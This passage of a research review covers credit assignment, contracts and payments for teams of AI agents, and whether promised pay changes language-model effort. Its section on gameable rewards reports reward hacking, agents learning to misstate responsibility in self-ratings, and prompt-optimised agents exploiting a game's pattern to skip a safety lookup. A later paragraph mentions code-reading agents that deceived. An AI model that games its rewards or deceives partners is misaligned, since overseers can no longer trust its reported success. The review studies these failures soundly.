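Dr. MAMR also had an advantage unrelated to credit, because the researchers first had to train the model on prepared examples to teach it to restart. But restarts seem to matter less than the other changes. On a set of Olympiad problems, the 7-billion-parameter team solved 52.3 per cent, compared with 50.6 per cent without restarts, 47.9 per cent with the division by turns restored, and 45.3 per cent without the influence score.

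### Leaving one agent out

Li and colleagues apply the difference reward more directly. One agent, the Thinker, writes out its reasoning about a mathematics problem, and another, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer. For each training problem, the Solver answers four times with the Thinker's reasoning and four times without it. The Thinker's credit is the result with its reasoning minus the result without it. This is 1 if only the answer with the reasoning is right, −1 if only the answer without it is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

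The Solver cannot be left out in the same way, because there would be no answer to score. Its credit combines the joint and solo results, with more weight on the joint result if the Thinker has been helpful so far.

This credit raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points in four models, compared with a shared reward under the same training algorithm. Across all the benchmarks, it did better than the shared reward in 13 comparisons and worse in five. On a set of 40 problems, one model gained 15 points and another lost 12.5. Li and colleagues trained each team only once and caution against reading much into small differences.

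The design may also add noise to the Thinker's credit. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average of the other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the four joint answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the four solo answers score 1, 0, 1 and 0. Subtracting each solo score from the matching joint score gives 0, 1, −1 and 0. The Thinker gets the same credit for its first attempt, which led to a right answer, as for its fourth, which led to a wrong one. The solo scores differ only by luck, since the Solver saw none of the Thinker's reasoning in those runs. Subtracting the average solo score instead would remove this noise, but GRPO's comparison would cancel out that subtraction and leave nearly the same signal as a shared reward.

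When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker after training, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models they tested, so the Solver was using the Thinker's reasoning. But they ran this test only on teams trained with the new credit, so it does not show that the Thinker contributed more than it would have under a shared reward.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) raised the possibility of using Shapley values instead, but described turning them into training signals for teams of language models as an open problem. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a method called SHARP for teams in which a planner splits a question into subtasks, and workers search the web or run code. Although SHARP is named after Shapley, it calculates a difference reward by hiding one worker's contribution to an attempt and checking whether the final answer is still right. The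 planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' positive credits. All agents also receive the shared reward, with the same weight as their individual credit, and a small reward for using tools correctly.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,975 questions that take several steps to answer, and tested it on four sets of questions. SHARP averaged 32.6 per cent, compared with 30.8 for MATPO, a similar team with only a shared reward, and 27.9 for a single trained agent. The paper's reported 14 per cent improvement over other teams is relative to an average that includes an untrained team. The improvement over MATPO is 1.75 percentage points, or about 6 per cent, and more than half of that gain comes from the one test set that resembles the training questions.

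On that set, giving individual credit to only the planner raised the score by 0.6 points, giving it to only the workers raised it by 1.0, and giving it to both raised it by 3.8. As with the shared payment to health workers and supervisors in Sierra Leone, rewarding both levels achieved more than the separate effects would suggest.

After training, about 13 per cent of calls to workers had positive credit and 4 per cent had negative credit. The result did not change when SHARP hid the other 83 per cent one at a time. Many of these calls may have been useless, but some could have been substitutes for each other. If two workers each find the decisive fact, hiding either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. A true Shapley value would give each half the credit. If SHARP did not also use the shared reward, neither worker would be rewarded for its search until the other had stopped searching.

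### The cost of a comparison and the choice of default

Checking every worker's contribution nearly doubled SHARP's training time, from about 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. The trained team used about 9 per cent less text to answer a question, so frequent use could offset some of the extra training time.

The original difference reward could take much less computation than one for language models. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that it requires only a record of what the agents did and the formula for the team's score. With language models, one agent's message changes what the next agents write, so the developer has to run those agents again or predict what they would have done. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) distinguishes these two approaches. Prediction takes less computation but introduces its own errors.

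For some tasks, a developer can calculate Shapley values from a single run. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) considers groups whose joint answer consists of everything their members report. The developer can score any subgroup by pooling only its members' findings. This misses any help that members gave each other earlier, so an agent that told a colleague where to look but reported nothing itself would get no credit.

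The developer also has to choose the default action. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* considers zero, some other fixed value, or an average over all the agent's possible actions. Suppose an agent's colleague in the complements project is working. If the default is to idle, the agent gets 0.4 for working and 0 for idling. If the default is an even mix of the two, it gets 0.2 for working and −0.2 for idling. Working is better by 0.4 in both cases, so the choice of default does not change which action the agent should learn.

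The choice of default message matters when the developer compares different agents. *The Trace Is the State* explains that using a blank message as the default shifts all of an agent's credits at one decision by the same amount, but the shift differs between decisions. An agent with an indispensable role could therefore receive high credit even for a poor message. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports a related problem. Measuring every agent's reward against one common average distorts the signals for agents with different typical rewards and can make training unstable.

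Alignment also requires that the comparison not depend on what the agent did. Li and colleagues meet this condition because the solo Solver never sees the Thinker's reasoning. Hiding one worker's reply in SHARP may not meet it, since the planner could already have repeated the reply's content in a later subtask. The worker would then get too little credit for a useful discovery.

### Rewards that agents can game

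A developer could avoid these comparisons by having another model judge each agent's contribution. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a model that scores individual steps of mathematical reasoning, but the run collapsed after about 30 training steps. They blame reward hacking, in which agents learn to raise a score without doing what it was meant to measure. Their own influence score has a similar weakness, because a message that misleads the next agent can be as influential as one that helps. The score for the final answer limits this risk but does not remove it.

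Li and colleagues also tested a method in which the agents rate themselves and each other. The team's reward is 1 for a right answer and -1 for a wrong one, and the ratings shift an agent's reward by at most 0.2. A high rating adds to an agent's reward after a right answer and to its penalty after a wrong one. If training also shapes the ratings, an agent could learn to claim responsibility when it expects success and deny it when it expects failure. The limit of 0.2 keeps such behaviour from outweighing the value of a correct answer.

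Even an accurate division of credit cannot correct a badly chosen team score. He and colleagues show this for agents that report findings, each with some probability q of being true. If the score is the share of all true findings that the team reports, reporting any claim that might be true raises the expected score, so agents learn to report everything. If a false claim instead lowers the score by c times as much as a true one raises it, reporting a claim raises the expected score only when q exceeds c / (1 + c). When c = 1, only claims that are more likely true than false are worth reporting.

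In Malenfant's game, the agents found a way to succeed without the effort the game was meant to encourage. Malenfant used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to improve its score. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the share of decisions in which agents looked up the unsafe option for their partners fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. In these games, the unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value, and the new instructions relied on this pattern to let agents avoid it without a lookup. When Malenfant changed the pattern but kept the instructions, team success fell to 12.5 per cent in one version and to zero in another.

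Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, compares pairs of games that look identical but have different unsafe options. It replays each game with and without an agent looking up the unsafe option, and credits the lookup with the improvement, minus a penalty for using it. No visible clue can identify the unsafe option in both games, so an agent has to find out which option is unsafe to do well. With this method, teams of Muse Spark 1.1 and of Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the unsafe option, warned each other and chose correctly almost every time, even when the pattern changed. Smaller open models often failed to act on the warnings. A developer can build such pairs only if she knows in advance which shortcuts to rule out, and this is easier in a small game than in open-ended work.

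## Do contracts and payments work between AI agents?

A developer who trains all the agents in a team can set each agent's reward. If the agents belong to different owners, no one can set all their rewards, but a principal or another agent can still promise payments. In reinforcement learning, a contract is a rule, fixed before the agents act, that changes their rewards based on their actions or the outcome. The agents then learn under the changed rewards.

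### Contracts that agents propose to each other

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) illustrates contracts between agents with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does. The contract makes any defector pay the other agent 1.5.

| | Rewards without the contract | Rewards with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 |
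| One cooperates, the other defects | −3 and 0 | −1.5 and −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2 and −2 | −2 and −2 |

With the contract, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both will accept it because each loses 1 instead of 2. The threat of the payment is enough to make both cooperate, so neither has to pay.

In the general method, one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if contracts can be detailed enough and every agent can observe everything, the agents reach the highest possible total reward in every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats. The proposer keeps all of the gain because it offers the others only as much as they would get by refusing. The guarantee fails if several agents can make proposals, since one may use its contract to improve its bargaining position before another's turn.

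An agent can't judge a contract until it has learned how everyone will behave under it. MOCA, a training method from Christoffersen and colleagues, therefore first has the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts. It then freezes that behaviour and trains them to propose, accept and reject contracts. The researchers tested it on five games with two, four and eight agents. In one, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, which earns nothing by itself, and a contract can pay up to 0.2 for each piece removed. In nearly all the more complex games, MOCA achieved at least as much total reward as a single controller trained to run every agent. But the researchers decided in advance what each contract could pay for, so the agents had to learn how much to pay for cleaning but didn't have to discover that it was worth paying for.

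*Get It in Writing* contrasts contracts with gifts, which cannot change a game's equilibria because a selfish agent has no reason to pay once it has received help. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) avoids this problem differently. An agent learns what to give others by estimating how its payments will change their learning and how their new behaviour will affect its own reward. In the simplest version, it knows the other agents' networks perfectly; otherwise, it has to estimate them.

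### A principal who learns what to pay

In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) have an outside principal make the payments under limited liability, which means she can't fine a defector. This makes cooperation more expensive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, she would have to pay each cooperator 1, and the total of 2 equals everything the agents gain by cooperating.

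The paper's main example has one agent and two tasks in a row. On each task, effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9, and success is worth about 1.56 to the principal. The formula from the first section gives a bonus of 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. With that bonus, the principal expects to gain 0.5 per task, and the agent expects to gain 0.1 after subtracting the cost of effort.

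When the principal and agent don't know these numbers, they can learn what to do by trial and error:

1. The principal starts with any payment rule, such as paying nothing.
2. With that rule fixed, the agent learns the long-term value of each action in each situation, leaving out the immediate payment. Adding the expected payment tells it how to respond to any contract it might be offered next.
3. With the agent's responses fixed, the principal learns how much each action is worth to her. She picks the best one and calculates the cheapest payments that make the agent prefer it.
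4. The two repeat steps 2 and 3 until the payments stop changing.

If the principal and the agent both solve their steps exactly, the procedure needs at most T + 1 rounds for a project with T periods. It in effect works backwards, settling the last period first. It also rules out threats the principal would not carry out. In the example, she could cut the first bonus to 0.9 by threatening to pay nothing for the second task if the first fails. Her expected total would rise from 1 to about 1.06 (1.04 in the paper, which leaves out the chance that an idle agent succeeds anyway). But after a failure she would rather pay for effort on the second task, so the agent has no reason to believe her.

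When learning is approximate, a payment that is slightly too low can make the agent switch to a completely different action. Ivanov and colleagues suggest adding small extra payments as a safety margin. In randomly generated decision problems, the principal came within 1 to 2 per cent of the best result even without these extra payments.

They then tried two agents in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a 7-by-7 grid. A coin is worth 1 to the agent of the same colour and 0.2 to the other, so the pair does best if each leaves the other's coins alone. The principal reached the highest total reward while paying out just over 30 per cent of it. The researchers also trained new agents from scratch under this payment rule, and the new agents followed the principal's recommendations in 80 to 90 per cent of situations. Paying agents a constant share of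 the rewards, with the same total spending, achieved much less because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others.

This is good evidence that payments can change what agents learn. But the version with several agents doesn't test moral hazard in teams, because the principal sees every action and can pay for it directly.

### Hidden actions and negotiated terms

Work from 2026 has started to fill that gap. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) presents a method for learning contracts for several agents whose actions the principal cannot see, and its authors knew of no earlier practical algorithm for this problem. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) considers an agent whose beliefs about the effects of its actions differ from the principal's. In the two-task example, an agent that thought effort raised the chance of success by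 only 0.4 would need a bonus of 2 instead of 1, so the principal has to learn what the agent believes.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study hidden effort in work delegated to a language model. The agent secretly chooses both the model and how much text it may generate. Suppose perfect work is worth 40 to the principal. A cheap model costs the agent 1 and delivers 60 per cent of that value, while a strong one costs 4 and delivers 80 per cent. The strong model adds 8 in value for 3 in cost, but an agent paid a share of the value will choose it only if the share is at least 3/8, which leaves the principal with 20. A share of 1/24 just covers the cost of the cheap model and leaves her with 23, so she chooses that share and accepts worse work.

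Sreenivas and Larson derive the best share for a more general model and find a threshold of this kind. They took the costs and quality levels from pairs of open language models answering mathematics and general knowledge questions. Simple learning programs then played the principal and agent, and ended up making choices close to the predicted ones. The language models themselves did not decide how to respond to the contract.

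In other experiments, the language models write the terms. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had them bargain while moving towards goals in a game where one side often has to help before the other returns the favour. Some contracts were compiled into computer code, while others were written in ordinary language and had to be interpreted. Self-negotiated contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. *CoopEval* (2026) has every agent propose a contract and chooses one by approval voting, so no single agent can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

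### Does a promise in a prompt change effort?

The agents in the Coin Game changed their behavior because training adjusted their networks in response to the payments. A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so a promised payment can affect it only as text in its input.

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, offered money to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table, with 20 runs per task. One prompt only asked for the solution. Four others varied whether the model was offered pay for each correct answer and whether it was told to act like a human participant, but none of these variations made a significant difference.

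The models had little room to respond to payment, though. They already solved at least 90 per cent of the problems in four of the tasks. Belotti and colleagues also set reasoning effort to "high" wherever a model allowed it and capped every answer at 2,048 tokens (fragments of words), so payment could not have made a model think for much longer.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used tasks on which better work was clearly possible. They first asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose repeatedly between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting various policies. Each model's choices formed a consistent ranking. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a fictional competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won.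 Three other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| Difference between the prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| The prompt urges the model to do its best, or does not | 76.8% |
| The prompt calls the model "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
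| Winning funds a harmful cause, or no cause is mentioned | 40.5% |

The result in the first row, based on 8,400 pairs of entries, is indistinguishable from chance overall and isn't significant for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the model to do its best helped in 25 of them, so the judges could detect better work and the models could produce it when asked. Some of that advantage may come from length, since models wrote more when urged to try hard and the judges tended to favour longer entries. The experiment tested charitable outcomes rather than payments to the model, so it complements Belotti and colleagues' result but doesn't replicate it.

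Models respond to payoffs in some prompts. In Malenfant's game, described in the previous section, an agent can pay to look up which of its partner's options is unsafe. When two copies of a model play the whole game and a lookup costs 0.30, they earn the same if both look this up as they do if both answer their own questions. In 45 games at each cost, GPT-5.6 Sol made the lookup 98.9 per cent of the time at 0.15, 70.0 per cent at 0.30 and 4.4 per cent at 0.40.

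A likely reason for the difference is that Malenfant's payoffs determine which action is best, while a bonus for adding numbers correctly doesn't change the right answer. Models may use payoffs to choose between actions but not to decide how hard to try. Their response to payoffs also depends heavily on the setting. In Malenfant's single-decision experiment, Claude Fable 5 nearly always made the lookup even though it lost by doing so. In the full game, its lookups fell from 55.6 per cent when they were free to 5.6 per cent at a cost of 0.15, even though lookups at that cost were still worthwhile for the pair. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how strongly an agent responds to a contract before relying on it.

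The company that runs a model may respond to money even if the model does not. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that an agent's behaviour is likely to reflect its provider's trade-off between the user's payment and the cost of the work. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used computation more sparingly after Anthropic changed how the agent decides how much to think. Users see this as the agent making less effort, although the provider made the choice.

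### Free-riding while the agents run

Language-model agents can also free-ride after training, when no reward is changing their weights. Researchers usually test this with a public goods game. In Christoffersen and colleagues' version with four agents, each unit an agent invests returns 0.3 to every agent, or 1.2 in total, so investing helps the group but leaves the investor 0.7 worse off. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, become free-riders in such games. This may be a correct response to the payoffs, since a self-interested player should contribute nothing.

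In other games, an agent may contribute nothing because it expects too little from the others, rather than because it is free-riding. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a game with two teams of five, in which team members' contributions multiply together. Every agent earns 20 if both teams produce at least 50, and pays 1 for each unit it contributes. If all ten contribute 6, each team produces about 54 and each agent keeps 14. If one contributes 5 instead, its team produces about 46 and everyone loses the reward. But if the others contribute nothing, an agent only loses by contributing. The remedy for low effort of this kind would be assurance that the others will work. The paper mainly claims that models' behaviour in such games predicts how well they perform together on scientific work, which would make these tests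 useful for choosing a team.

An agent may also think less for itself merely because it expects peers. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tests this by leading a model to expect peers without letting it exchange messages with them, which separates the effect of expecting peers from the effect of reading their work. The test does not fully separate reduced effort from deference, because a model that gives up its own answer may be conforming to others rather than saving effort.

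Doubling every payoff in a game does not change the best choice for an agent that maximises its expected payoff. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) had five models play 10,000 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas at ten scales and in five languages, and reports that the scale affects cooperation. A principal who calibrated a contract with small sums could therefore get different behaviour with large ones.

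### Where the comparison with workers breaks down

A developer who trains her own agents has no budget to balance, but Ivanov and colleagues still treat payments as a cost. This makes sense if the agents have different owners and the payments are real money. Payment between agents can also be impossible. *CoopEval* points out that a benefit may be worth much less to the agent that receives it than to the one that gives it up.

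Commitment can be easier for software than for people. Christoffersen and colleagues' agents can't break a contract, because the environment changes their rewards automatically once they accept it. Contracts in ordinary language still need someone to interpret and enforce them. Programs that can read each other's code have another way to commit, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language-model agents with this ability both cooperated and deceived.

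A developer can also record everything her agents write and do. This removes the hidden actions that cause moral hazard only if she can tell useful work from useless work in the record. A customer of another company's agent may not even know which model did the job.

Unlike human teammates, two copies of one model will make the same choice if they read the same prompt and choose without randomness. If they account for this, the copies in the first section's two-task examples would compare both working with both idling, so a bonus of 6 / (0.7 − 0.1) = 10 would be enough for each, instead of 15 for complements or 30 for substitutes. Whether real copies reason this way needs to be tested, and experiments that only pair a model with itself cannot settle it. If the copies share weights during training, a payment to one also changes the other.

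The developer decides how much an AI agent's future matters to it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes rewarding personal assistants that work for someone over many weeks with continued service, retained memory and reputation. A principal has to accept how patient a human worker is, but she can change an AI agent's patience by deciding what it remembers. However, a promise of future work can only motivate an agent whose behaviour already depends on that future.

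### Contracts or direct rewards?

Ivanov and colleagues' main argument for contracts is that direct reward design assumes control over every agent's training and ignores what the intervention costs. A contract leaves each owner in charge of its own agent, and the principal only needs to see the results she pays for. They also found that well-targeted payments can achieve full cooperation in the Coin Game with a modest subsidy.

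In Ivanov and colleagues' experiments, the principal could use the agent's own estimates of what each action was worth while she learned what to pay. They then tested her payments on agents she had not trained. A company dealing with a competitor's agent would have to learn what to pay from the agent's behaviour alone, and each underpayment along the way could lead to a failed task.

Agents under a contract can also exploit a badly chosen measure. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield with the idea that a model's training reward is a contract, and that reward hacking happens because no contract covers every situation. If the agents in the river game could dump waste as well as remove it, paying them for each piece removed would reward them for dumping more.

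A developer who controls all the agents gains little by having them pay each other, because she can give each one a difference reward without a budget or anyone's consent. Contracts are more useful between organisations, provided the payment goes to someone who can retrain the agent or change how much computation it uses. A customer who can only promise a bonus in the prompt will probably get better results by asking for careful work.
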